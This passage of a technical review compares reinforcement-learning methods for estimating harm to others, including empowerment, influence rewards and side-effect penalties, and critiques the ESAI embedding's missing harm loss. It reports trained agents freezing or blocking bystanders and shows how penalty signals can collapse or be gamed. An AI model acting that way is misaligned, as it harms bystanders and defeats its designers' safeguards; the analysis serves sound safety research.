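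Even with accurate value functions, the method can misjudge harm. The basic formula allows a gain for one person to offset a loss for another. The variant that caps each value function at its starting level prevents this, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that the agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. For example, a robot could flatten plants worth 4 to the gardener, then do weeding worth 4 to her, and lose no reward.

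The agent may also prefer never to finish if it expects a bad score, because it faces the consequences for others only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal policy will finish the task if the task can be completed, every step is penalized and there is no discounting. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that make them comparable.

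### The agent's own values in another's place

An agent that knows nothing about other people's goals could use its own as a guide. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a method based on the golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated. The method extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards.

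After each step, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places. Its ordinary network estimates how good that state would be for the agent itself, and this estimate stands in for the other agent's welfare. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict

$$\beta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

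where β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 this is standard Q-learning, and as β approaches 0 the agent considers only its estimate of the other's value. Both values of Q come from the selfish network. The agent therefore compares positions one step ahead, on the assumption that whoever occupies them will act selfishly from then on.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode, and a harmed cat leaves the room. A selfish robot therefore has a reason to harm the cat, which is the only danger to it. Over five runs per setting, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average. They eventually learned to survive without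 harming it. An explicit label, a penalty of 100 for harming the cat, also reduced harm.

In the second experiment, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery each one collects is worth 1.0 to it, the second 0.9, and so on. If the robot takes all nine, the total value is 5.4. If one takes five and the other four, it is 7.4. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller party's reward divided by the total, which gives 0 when the robot takes everything and 0.92 for the five-four split. Equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5. At 1.0 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it collected fewer than the human did.

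The human and the robot value batteries in exactly the same way here, so the robot's own values are a perfect guide to the human's. They would be a poor guide to the gardener's, because a delivery robot gets no reward from flowers and would rate a flattened bed as highly as a healthy one. The robot could also mistake something harmful for a benefit. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into the wall, but a cat would not like being plugged in.

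They suggest restricting empathy to broadly shared harms such as physical damage, or letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. Someone would have to specify which harms are shared, and the signal would be a harm label. The experiments also relied on hand-written code to swap the agents, even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view.

### Gaps between rewards

In some multi-agent environments, agents can see each other's rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used this information in a model from behavioural economics. Agent i, one of N, has the utility

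$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

where α is the weight on having less than others and β the weight on having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. Because agents in a longer game earn rewards at different times, the learning version compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

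Groups of five agents played two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of guilty agents did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent could prevent overharvesting by fining the others. Each fine took 1 from its own reward and 50 from its target's.

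*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports final collective rewards for inequity-averse agents of 275 in Cleanup, against 89 for ordinary agents, and 750 in Harvest, against 485. Much of the benefit comes from timing. Overharvesting brings rewards immediately and losses later, so guilt or a fine gives the agent an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal, the benefit disappeared.

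However, inequality can be a very inaccurate measure of harm. If the gardener's robot crosses the planted bed, it earns 5 and leaves her at −4, a gap of 9. If it goes round, it earns 3 and leaves her at 0, a gap of 3. A guilt weight above one third is enough to make the robot go round. But if the gardener starts at 20, crossing leaves her at 16, still well ahead of the robot, so the guilt penalty is zero even though she loses the same 4. If the robot's utility also includes an envy penalty, her loss increases that utility by narrowing her lead.

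Hughes and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in a game with two players in separate rooms. The player with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the uncollected apples from the other room. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing, while ordinary agents never did. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group shared it.

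An agent that can see everyone's rewards could add them to its own instead. But a high total can hide harm to individuals, as with the two medical treatments. Jaques and colleagues tried this approach and found that collective reward increased in both games, but individual rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, no solution with a collective reward above 20 gave every agent a reward above zero.

### States that remain reachable

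Methods for limiting side effects need no information about other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, analyse them as penalties of the form

$$r - \beta\, d(s;\,\bar{s})$$

where s is the state the agent has reached, $\bar{s}$ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the penalty weight. The baseline has the same role as the default action in a definition of harm, and a bad choice creates perverse incentives.

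One option is to compare the current state with the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating is an irreversible change. Comparing with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start avoids this, but it causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline.

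Krakovna and colleagues recommend a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo a rescue. To detect delayed effects, the method simulates what follows if the agent stays inactive after either acting or doing nothing at that step. For example, if the agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at first but later breaks in the simulation where the agent acted and not in the other.

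The measure of distance matters as well. A simple measure asks whether the agent can return to the baseline state. After any irreversible change it cannot, so the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states x:

$$d_{RR}(s;\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(\bar{s};x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here |𝒮| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. R is 1 if the agent is already at x, decreases as the trip gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can't reach x.

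*Attainable utility preservation*, a method by Turner and colleagues, replaces access to states with the ability to earn rewards. It takes a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task, and penalises changes in how well the agent could do on each:

$$d_{AU}(s;\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_q(\bar{s})-V_q(s)\big|$$

where $V_q(s)$ is the best return the agent could get from state s if q were its reward. In the gridworld experiments, both measures avoided interference and offsetting when Krakovna and colleagues combined them with the stepwise baseline. They also passed a test in which the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. The simpler measure failed that test with every baseline.

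A remaining weakness of relative reachability is that it penalizes each additional breakage less than the one before. Suppose a room contains n vases, each either intact or broken, so there are $2^n$ possible states. If we ignore travel time, breaking k vases puts a fraction $1 - 2^{-k}$ of the states out of reach. The penalty is 0.5 for the first broken vase, 0.25 for the second and less than 0.001 for the tenth. An agent that has already broken nine vases therefore has almost no reason to avoid breaking the tenth. Attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per intact vase gives every breakage the same penalty, but the designer must have thought to include the vases.

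Turner and colleagues first used randomly selected auxiliary rewards in simple problems, then moved to SafeLife, a more complicated environment based on Conway's Game of Life. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a single auxiliary reward worked well there. Turner and colleagues computed it with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress what the agent sees. This suggests that the designer may not need to list everything worth preserving, at least where most damage also changes what the agent could achieve.

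Krakovna and colleagues note that both measures are special cases of a weighted sum of changes in value. If the value were the gardener's and only decreases counted, the sum would be her expected harm, with inaction as the default. But these methods use the agent's own access and abilities. Suppose a robot locks the garden gate and keeps the key. The robot loses almost nothing, because it can unlock the gate whenever it likes, but the gardener cannot get in. Attainable utility also penalises increases, so a robot could lose reward for repairing a broken path that it and the gardener both use.

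### The state people have already arranged

People often arrange a place to suit themselves before an agent arrives. Shah and colleagues proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that an agent could infer preferences from this arrangement. It considers which goals would have led people to leave the world as it now is, and gives more weight to the goals that make the present state likely. In Bayesian terms,

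$$P(\theta \mid s_0) \propto P(\theta)\,P(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

where θ is a possible set of preferences and $s_0$ is the state when the agent arrives.

For example, suppose the robot knows that 20 people have walked past the flower bed and finds it intact. If people didn't care about the bed, each might have cut across it with probability 0.5, and the chance that nobody did would be about one in a million. If they cared and each walked around it with probability 0.95, the chance of finding it intact would be 36 per cent. The intact bed is therefore strong evidence that people want it left alone, although nobody has labelled anything as harmful.

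The inference depends on what the robot believes about the past. If the gardener planted the bed that morning and nobody has passed since, an intact bed is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it provides no evidence. If careless neighbours trampled it last week, the robot might conclude that nobody values the ground.

### Other people's options

An agent can protect the options of the people around it instead of its own. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of their method that replaces value functions with a list of other agents' skills and the states in which each skill can start. The reward increases with the probability that the next agent will be able to use its skill.

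In their example, five agents may need a key to the mail room, but each can enter only some of the places where the acting agent could leave it. With a coefficient of 1 for others, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With a coefficient of 5, it goes further, to a room that four can enter. Ignoring discounting, increasing access from 40 to 80 per cent is worth two extra steps at that coefficient. With a coefficient of 25, the agent goes further still, to a common area that everyone can use.

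Keeping options open for some can harm others. For example, a deer's ability to eat vegetables counts as a skill, so the agent has a reason to leave the garden gate open unless the designer gives that skill a negative weight.

Franzmeyer and colleagues, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), trained an assistant to increase the number of choices available to another agent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe this as a simpler relative of *empowerment*, because it depends only on the other agent's states and not on its actions. The version of empowerment they use themselves is

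$$E^H(s) = I\big(A_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\big)$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's next H actions and the state that follows, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. If a person has four equally likely moves that lead to four different places, her empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that trying either one leaves her where she is, it falls to 1.5 bits. If they block all four, it is zero.

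An assistant that maximises someone's empowerment can help without knowing her goal. Earlier experiments mostly paired one assistant with one person, however. Yang and colleagues added a bystander who is not the target of the assistance. They define the bystander's disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's total discounted empowerment over an episode, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in this case one that acts at random. During training, the assistant received no reward for the bystander's empowerment and no penalty for reducing it.

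The experiments used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, 100 for each level of capability. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved once reached, and boxes could block their way. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

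| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants learned to obstruct the bystander. Some stood on the bystander's goal, and others arranged boxes into a narrow gap and blocked it. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to do this because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random.

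These percentages are shares of layouts and don't measure how serious the losses were. They also depend on the reference policy, as in the example of the robot that could have watered a dying bed. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant never moves the box that blocks the way out. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, leaving the bystander trapped would count as no loss.

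Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts. The original empowerment maximiser had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The designer must also decide how much weight to give each person, as with caring coefficients.

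A more basic limitation is that empowerment measures control rather than welfare. Flattening the gardener's flowers would hardly change her empowerment, because it barely affects where she can walk over the next three steps, the horizon used in these experiments. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues raise the related concern that empowerment may respond to features people have no interest in controlling. A robot could increase the gardener's empowerment by leaving a panel of useless switches in her shed.

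### Influence and the problem of sign

An agent can estimate how much it affects others without knowing anything about their goals or rewards. Jaques and colleagues use such an estimate as a reward for influencing other agents' actions. The influence of agent k's action $a_k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde{a}_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde{a}_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde{a}_k \mid s_j)\Big]$$

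where $s_j$ is what agent j observes. The first distribution describes what j is likely to do given k's actual action. The second averages over the actions k could have taken, written $\tilde{a}_k$. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its task reward and $c_k$.

Like a measure of harm, the influence reward makes a counterfactual comparison, but it doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Suppose a robot is equally likely to bring a gardener water or to drive at her. She carries on gardening with probability 0.9 if it brings water and 0.1 if it drives at her, which averages to 0.5. Both actions shift the probability by the same amount from that average, so helping her and chasing her away each earn an influence reward of 0.53 bits.

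In one test, an agent could eat from an unlimited supply of apples straight away or first release another agent from a box. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. These agents may have looked altruistic only because the environment offered a dramatic way to help and no equally dramatic way to harm. If the other agent had started out free, shutting it in the box could also have earned a large influence reward.

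The results in Cleanup and Harvest were also mostly positive:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence on actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat ordinary agents on collective reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movement whether apples had appeared outside their view. Its influence was useful because agents benefit from this information. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also influence others in non-cooperative ways, and that cooperation may depend on the environment.

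Their second experiment partly solves this problem. Agents could send messages, and they earned the influence reward only for the effect of these messages. Listeners chose their actions to earn their own task reward, so they could learn to ignore messages that didn't help them. Across 100 experimental conditions per game, agents that others influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The listener's freedom to ignore messages makes influence a sign of benefit rather than harm. But this works best when agents meet repeatedly and learn to ignore those that lie, and it would not help the gardener, because she cannot ignore a robot in her flower bed.

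Influence, the agent's control over another person, also differs from the empowerment that Yang and colleagues measure, which is the person's own control over what happens. An assistant that freezes a bystander can gain a great deal of influence over them while taking away all of their control.

Influence can also miss harm entirely. If the robot flattens the garden bed while the gardener is asleep, the damage doesn't change her next action, so the measured influence is zero.

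Each signal relies on an assumption that does the work a harm label would otherwise do:

| Signal | What the agent has to know | Assumption that replaces the label |
|---|---|---|
| Others' expected future value | A distribution over their value functions | The distribution includes what they really value |
| The agent's own values in another's place | Where others are and what it would experience there | Others gain and lose from the same things as the agent |
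| Gaps between rewards | Everyone's rewards | Inequality indicates that someone is being treated badly |
| Relative reachability | Which states it can reach now and after inaction | What harms people also reduces the agent's access to states |
| Attainable utility | A set of auxiliary rewards | What harms people also changes what the agent could achieve |
| The state people have arranged | How people behave and how long they have been there | People would have left the place different if they did not care about it |
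| Others' choices or skills | What others can do from each state | People are better off with more options |
| Others' empowerment | How their actions affect later states | People are better off with more control over what happens |
| Influence on others | How others respond to each of its actions | Changing what people do is good for them |

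## Training a harm estimator on its own counterfactual forecasts

Each signal in the table above uses information about other people or an assumption about what usually harms them. ESAI relies instead on the agent's forecasts of its own internal state. The agent keeps a vector called the internal alignment embedding. Rathva and colleagues intend the vector's length to represent predicted harm to others. The agent forecasts what the vector would become under each available action. After acting, it loses reward if the vector is far from the low-harm forecasts.

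If the length of the embedding tracks harm, the agent can use that length to compare its actions. But the published equations don't ensure that the length tracks harm.

### Updating the embedding

At each step t, agent i computes a new embedding:

$$E_{i,t+1} = \gamma_E E_{i,t} + u_{i,t} - \alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} L_{ij}E_{j,t}, \qquad u_{i,t} = g_\phi(z, a, r)$$

where z is the agent's observation, a its action and r its task reward. The first term carries over part of the old embedding. At the suggested setting of $\gamma_E = 0.9$, an embedding of length 4 falls to 3.6 after one step if nothing else changes, and takes about seven steps to halve. The second term, u, is what the latest step adds, and a neural network $g_\phi$ with parameters φ computes it. The third mixes in the embeddings of neighbouring agents, where α sets the strength of the mixing and L describes which agents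 are connected.

The update network $g_\phi$ doesn't receive the state that follows the action. A robot that can't see the bed makes the same observation, takes the same action and earns the same 5 whenever it crosses. Its network therefore has to add the same amount to the embedding each time, although the gardener sometimes loses 4 and sometimes nothing. The network could add more at the next step if the robot then saw crushed plants. If the robot sees the bed before crossing, its network can add 4 for crossing a planted bed and 0 otherwise.

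### Forecasting each action

A second network, $h_\psi$, forecasts the next embedding for every candidate action a:

$$\hat{E}^{(a)}_{i,t+1} = h_\psi\big(z_{i,t},\, a,\, r_{i,t},\, \mathrm{read}(H_{i,t})\big)$$

where read(H) is a summary of the agent's memory. The network's forecast loss is its squared error for the action taken. But the embedding it tries to match comes from $g_\phi$, so this loss only measures whether two networks inside the same agent agree. No information about the gardener's actual loss enters the comparison.

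Because the loss covers only the action taken, errors about the alternatives can persist. Suppose a robot always crosses, and correctly forecasts that its embedding after a planted crossing will be 4. If it wrongly forecasts 4 for going round as well, crossing looks no worse than going round. Training never corrects this error because the robot never goes round. Occasional random choices would help, but a policy usually makes fewer of them as training goes on.

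A proposed correction for reusing old experience could make this problem worse. It weights each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that recorded it, capped at 2. Suppose the robot used to go round the bed half the time and now does so 1 per cent of the time. Recorded crossings get a weight of 1.98, and recorded trips round the bed, which are the robot's only evidence about the alternative, get 0.02.

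The reward input creates another difficulty. After the agent crosses, the equation requires a forecast for going round with a reward of 5. Going round always gives a reward of 3, so the network has never been trained on this combination. The training loop in an appendix makes its forecasts before the agent acts, using the previous step's reward, but trains the network on the current step's reward. If the network learns to infer the embedding from the reward, its forecasts for the alternatives will depend on an outdated reward.

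Forecasting every action also takes a lot of computation. Rathva and colleagues estimate that in a small gridworld with six actions, ESAI adds about 4.5 times the computation of an ordinary policy-gradient agent. They suggest forecasting only the actions that the policy considers most likely. But if a robot nearly always drives through flower beds, the forecasts could then leave out the only harmless route.

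### The reference and alignment regret

The agent combines its forecasts into a reference embedding, with more weight on those that predict less harm:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) = \frac{\exp(-\|\hat{E}^{(a)}\|/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(-\|\hat{E}^{(a')}\|/\tau)}, \qquad \hat{E}^{\text{ref}} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\hat{E}^{(a)}$$

This weighting is called a *softmin*. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the lowest forecast. At a very low temperature, the reference is the forecast for the action with the least predicted harm. A higher temperature blends the forecasts more evenly.

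The penalty, called alignment regret, is the squared distance between the embedding that resulted and the reference, plus a term for neighbouring agents:

$$AR_{i,t} = \big\|E_{i,t+1} - \hat{E}^{\text{ref}}_{i,t+1}\big\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\|E_{j,t}\|$$

where κ is the weight on the neighbours' embeddings.

Suppose a robot makes one delivery past a planted bed, with no neighbours and an embedding that is a single number. It correctly forecasts 4 for crossing the bed and 0 for going round. At temperature 1, crossing has a weight of $e^{-4}/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.018, in the reference. The reference is therefore about $4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.07$, and the penalty for crossing is $(4 - 0.07)^2$.

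| Temperature | Weight on crossing | Reference | Penalty for crossing | Penalty for going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 15.4 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.6 | 5.7 | 2.6 |

At temperature 10, the robot receives a penalty even for going round, because a squared distance penalises embeddings below the reference as well as above it. The definition of harm relative to a default action avoids this by counting only losses.

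The weights depend on the temperature relative to the size of the forecasts, so the result at temperature 10 can also occur within the suggested schedule, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0.01. With forecasts of 0.4 and 0, crossing would have the same 40 per cent weight at temperature 1, and the penalty for going round would again be almost half the penalty for crossing. The equations don't determine how large the embeddings should be.

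At low temperatures, the least harmful action in the agent's forecasts serves as the reference. This sensibly avoids penalizing unavoidable harm. If both actions lead to an embedding of 4, the reference is also 4 and neither action incurs a penalty. It also settles the dispute about failing to help by penalizing it. If a robot passes a bed of dying plants that it could have watered, and the resulting embedding is 4 where watering would have given 0, the robot incurs the full penalty of 16. A designer who thinks the robot had no duty to water the bed would need a different reference.

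With more than one dimension, the penalty can rank actions in the wrong order. The forecast harm is the length of a vector, but the regret measures distance between vectors, which also depends on their directions. Suppose three actions lead to these embeddings, and the temperature is 0.01:

| Action | Embedding | Length (predicted harm) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
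| C | (2.2, 2.2) | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The reference is (1.5, 1.5), halfway between A and B. C is the most harmful action according to the agent's own forecasts, but it has by far the smallest penalty because its embedding points in the same direction as the reference. The suggested embedding has 32 dimensions, so such cases could easily arise. Penalising the difference between the lengths would avoid the problem.

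### Memory and neighbouring agents

The agent's memory, H, is a table with an entry for each pairing of an embedding component with a feature of the observation. An entry changes when its component and feature are active at the same time, and all entries fade by 2 per cent per step, so the memory spans about 50 steps. Rathva and colleagues hope the memory will help the agent connect delayed harm with earlier observations. The forecast network also needs the memory because it doesn't receive the current embedding, nine-tenths of which carries over into the embedding it has to forecast.

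The update equation mixes the embeddings of neighbouring agents, with more mixing between agents whose learned identities are similar. This could lead agents to favour others like themselves, so a separate training term discourages strong connections between similar agents. The regret also penalises each agent for the length of its neighbours' embeddings. At the suggested weight of 0.5, a neighbour with an embedding of length 4 adds 2 to the regret in the regret equation, but 8 in the training loop, which squares the length.

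Each embedding represents the harm its owner does to others, so both mechanisms spread information about who causes harm but not about who suffers it. A gardener who harms nobody would have an embedding near zero even if robots were flattening her plants. Rathva and Mishra acknowledge that their 2026 experiment does not meaningfully test the multi-agent components.

### Where harm enters

The 2025 paper assumes a harm signal that does not depend on the policy's parameters, can be computed from each transition, and has an upper limit. It also assumes that average harm, given the embedding, is "monotonically related" to the embedding's length.

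This last condition assumes the result that training is supposed to produce. It also isn't quite strong enough, because a monotonic relationship can be decreasing. If longer embeddings corresponded to less harm, the condition would still hold, but the penalty would push the agent toward more harm.

An appendix instead says that the embedding is a learned proxy, trained through counterfactual consistency and policy gradients "rather than explicit ground-truth harm labels". The two descriptions could be compatible if "labels" meant only human annotations and a harm function supplied the training signal. The harm signal should then appear somewhere in the training procedure.

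It doesn't appear in the training loop in the same appendix. In each episode, the agents act, update their embeddings, calculate their regret and subtract it from their rewards. The loop then updates the policy on the penalised rewards, and the forecast network on its own errors. Finally, it updates φ, the parameters of the update network, to reduce a loss called $L_{\text{IAE}}$. The paper gives no formula for this loss and refers only to the update equation, which specifies how to calculate an embedding but not what the embedding should be.

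The paper's combined training objective doesn't fill the gap. It contains the policy's loss, a term for the policy's randomness, and terms that limit the memory and the connections between agents. According to the limitations section, demonstrations of good behaviour are another possible source of information, and biased demonstrations would produce misaligned embeddings. But the training loop doesn't use demonstrations.

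Rathva and Mishra's 2026 paper keeps the assumed harm signal but omits the fourth condition. Its definition of ESAI requires that training supervise the embedding "to forecast alignment-relevant outcomes", but the paper gives no loss for the update network or the forecast network. Apart from the assumption, the harm signal appears only in the plain reward penalty that the paper leaves for future comparison. The paper links to public code, which must use some loss if it trains the update network, but the equations don't show whether that loss uses the harm signal.

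As evidence that the embedding represents harm, Rathva and Mishra report that its distance from the reference was 3.63 for a selfish action and about 0 for a helpful one. These distances don't rule out the possibility that the embedding tracked only the agent's own reward, which the update network receives. The selfish action earned a reward of 5 and the helpful one earned 1, so an embedding that tracked only reward could produce distances of about 4 and 0.

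### Embeddings that satisfy the equations without tracking harm

If the update network always outputs zero, the embeddings stay at zero whatever the agents do, because the training loop starts them there. The forecast network can then learn to output zero too, which makes its loss zero. The reference and the regret, including the part for neighbours, are then also zero, so the robot faces no penalty for crossing the planted bed.

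This useless embedding is also optimal for a separate alignment objective in the paper, which favours short embeddings. It also satisfies the paper's main theoretical result, a proof that embeddings stay bounded under certain conditions. Rathva and colleagues state that a bounded embedding need not be aligned, and they leave open whether training leads agents to behave in ways that benefit the group.

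The forecast loss doesn't favour harm over other quantities the agent can predict. In the one-step delivery, the update network can compute any function of the robot's observation, action and reward, and the forecast network can learn to match it. The table compares four possible embeddings for a delivery past a planted bed, all of which allow a forecast loss of zero.

| What the embedding represents | Value for crossing | Value for going round | Penalty for crossing | Penalty for going round |
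|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener's loss | 4 | 0 | 15.4 | 0.005 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own reward | 5 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| The gardener's loss, reversed | 0 | 4 | 0.005 | 15.4 |

The penalties are for temperature 1. An embedding that copies the robot's reward would discourage the robot from crossing by the same amount whether the bed was planted or empty, so the penalty would only look like consideration for the gardener. The reversed embedding would push the robot to cross the planted bed. Similarly, a probe of a language model can be perfectly consistent but have harmful and harmless swapped.

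Whether training would produce one of these embeddings depends on the missing loss. If the update network were trained to minimise the forecast error or the regret, it could do so by outputting zero. Training it on the policy's penalised reward would also favour a zero embedding, because that removes the penalty.

A simple loss that would rule out these failures in the one-step delivery is

$$L_{\text{IAE}} = \big(\|E_{i,t+1}\| - h_t\big)^2$$

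where $h_t$ is the harm signal. After a planted crossing, the zero embedding would have a loss of 16 and the copy of the robot's reward a loss of 1. The reversed embedding would have a loss of 16 for either action. But an agent trained this way would be learning from explicit harm labels, produced by a harm function.

The conflict between the assumption and the appendix therefore affects what ESAI learns. If the harm signal enters the loss, ESAI learns to forecast labelled harm; otherwise, nothing in the equations connects the embedding to the gardener in particular. A designer could avoid labels by training the update network on one of the signals from the previous section, such as a fall in other agents' rewards. The embedding's connection to harm would then depend on the assumption behind that signal.

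### What a target network can and cannot prevent

Rathva and colleagues warn of a related failure they call *predictor-policy collusion*, in which the forecast network learns to forecast "what the policy will do" instead of the harm that would result. This could happen because the policy's actions determine which embeddings the network learns to predict, and the network's forecasts determine which actions the policy avoids.

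One of their derivations shows how this might happen. They calculate how the regret changes with the forecast network's parameters, and present this as a way to learn harm prediction and embedding dynamics together. But suppose the robot has just crossed a planted bed, with an embedding of 4 and a penalty of 15.4. Changing the parameters to reduce the regret would raise the forecast for going round. Once that forecast reached 4, the penalty would be zero, and the forecast for crossing would still be correct. The training loop prevents this from happening directly by updating the forecast network only on its own errors.

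To weaken the remaining feedback, the agent makes its counterfactual forecasts with a *target network*, a slow-moving copy of the forecast network. After each update, the copy's parameters become a weighted average:

$$\psi_{\text{target}} \leftarrow 0.995\,\psi_{\text{target}} + 0.005\,\psi$$

If the main network's parameters change suddenly and then stay constant, the copy takes about 138 updates to move halfway towards them. A brief error in the main network therefore has little effect on the reference. Rathva and colleagues predict that without the copy, forecast errors would oscillate and behaviour towards others would worsen, but they leave testing this to future work.

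They compare this mechanism with a similar one in BYOL, a method for learning to represent images without labels. BYOL creates two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. One network processes the first version and is trained to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for the second. If both networks gave one identical output for every image, the prediction would be perfect but the representation would be useless. This failure is called *collapse*, and the zero embedding is an example.

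BYOL usually avoids collapse in practice, even though its loss does not rule it out. Tian, Chen and Ganguli studied why in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021), using networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. They found that avoiding collapse required both an extra prediction layer on the learning network and a rule that training must not adjust the target to make it easier to predict. The slow-moving copy was not strictly necessary.

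This is limited reassurance for ESAI, because its slow-moving copy has a different role. In BYOL, the copy produces the output that the main network tries to predict. In ESAI, the forecast network tries to predict the output of the update network, which has no slow-moving copy. ESAI's copy, the target network, only supplies the reference for the penalty. If the update network's output collapsed to zero, the forecasts would follow. The target network could delay this, but it would also move towards zero with every update.

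Avoiding collapse wouldn't be enough to produce a harm estimator. A good BYOL representation retains a lot of information about images, but to identify which ones contain a cat, researchers typically train a small classifier on the representations of labelled images. Likewise, an embedding that varied richly with the robot's situation could contain information about harm, but to extract it, the designer would need some examples of harm or another signal that distinguished harmful outcomes from the rest.

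### Training the forecaster first

A designer can break the loop between policy and forecaster by training the forecaster beforehand and then keeping it fixed. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, with a method called CASTLE for agents that learn separately, without communicating. CASTLE isn't a harm estimator, but one of its two world models predicts the short-term social consequences of each action.

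To train this model, CASTLE returns a simulator to a saved state and tries each of the agent's five available actions four times, following the results for five steps each time. The other agents follow policies drawn from an earlier population, so they can respond to what the agent does. CASTLE records the agent's progress on its task, its distance from relevant agents and objects, certain interactions, and the return it earns. The model learns to predict the averages of these measurements, using the agent's own recent history and a candidate action as inputs.

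Unlike ESAI's forecast loss, this training tests the forecasts for every action. In the delivery example, the simulator would return to the same morning and try both crossing and going round. Even if the robot always crossed, the training could then correct a mistaken forecast about going round.

The simulator also protects against collapse, because a model that gave the same prediction for everything would make large errors. Training also penalises the model if its internal summaries of different actions vary too little. Before using a model, Martinez and colleagues check that its summaries vary and that it still ranks the actions correctly by progress and distance. Both world models stay frozen while the policy learns, so the policy cannot alter their predictions.

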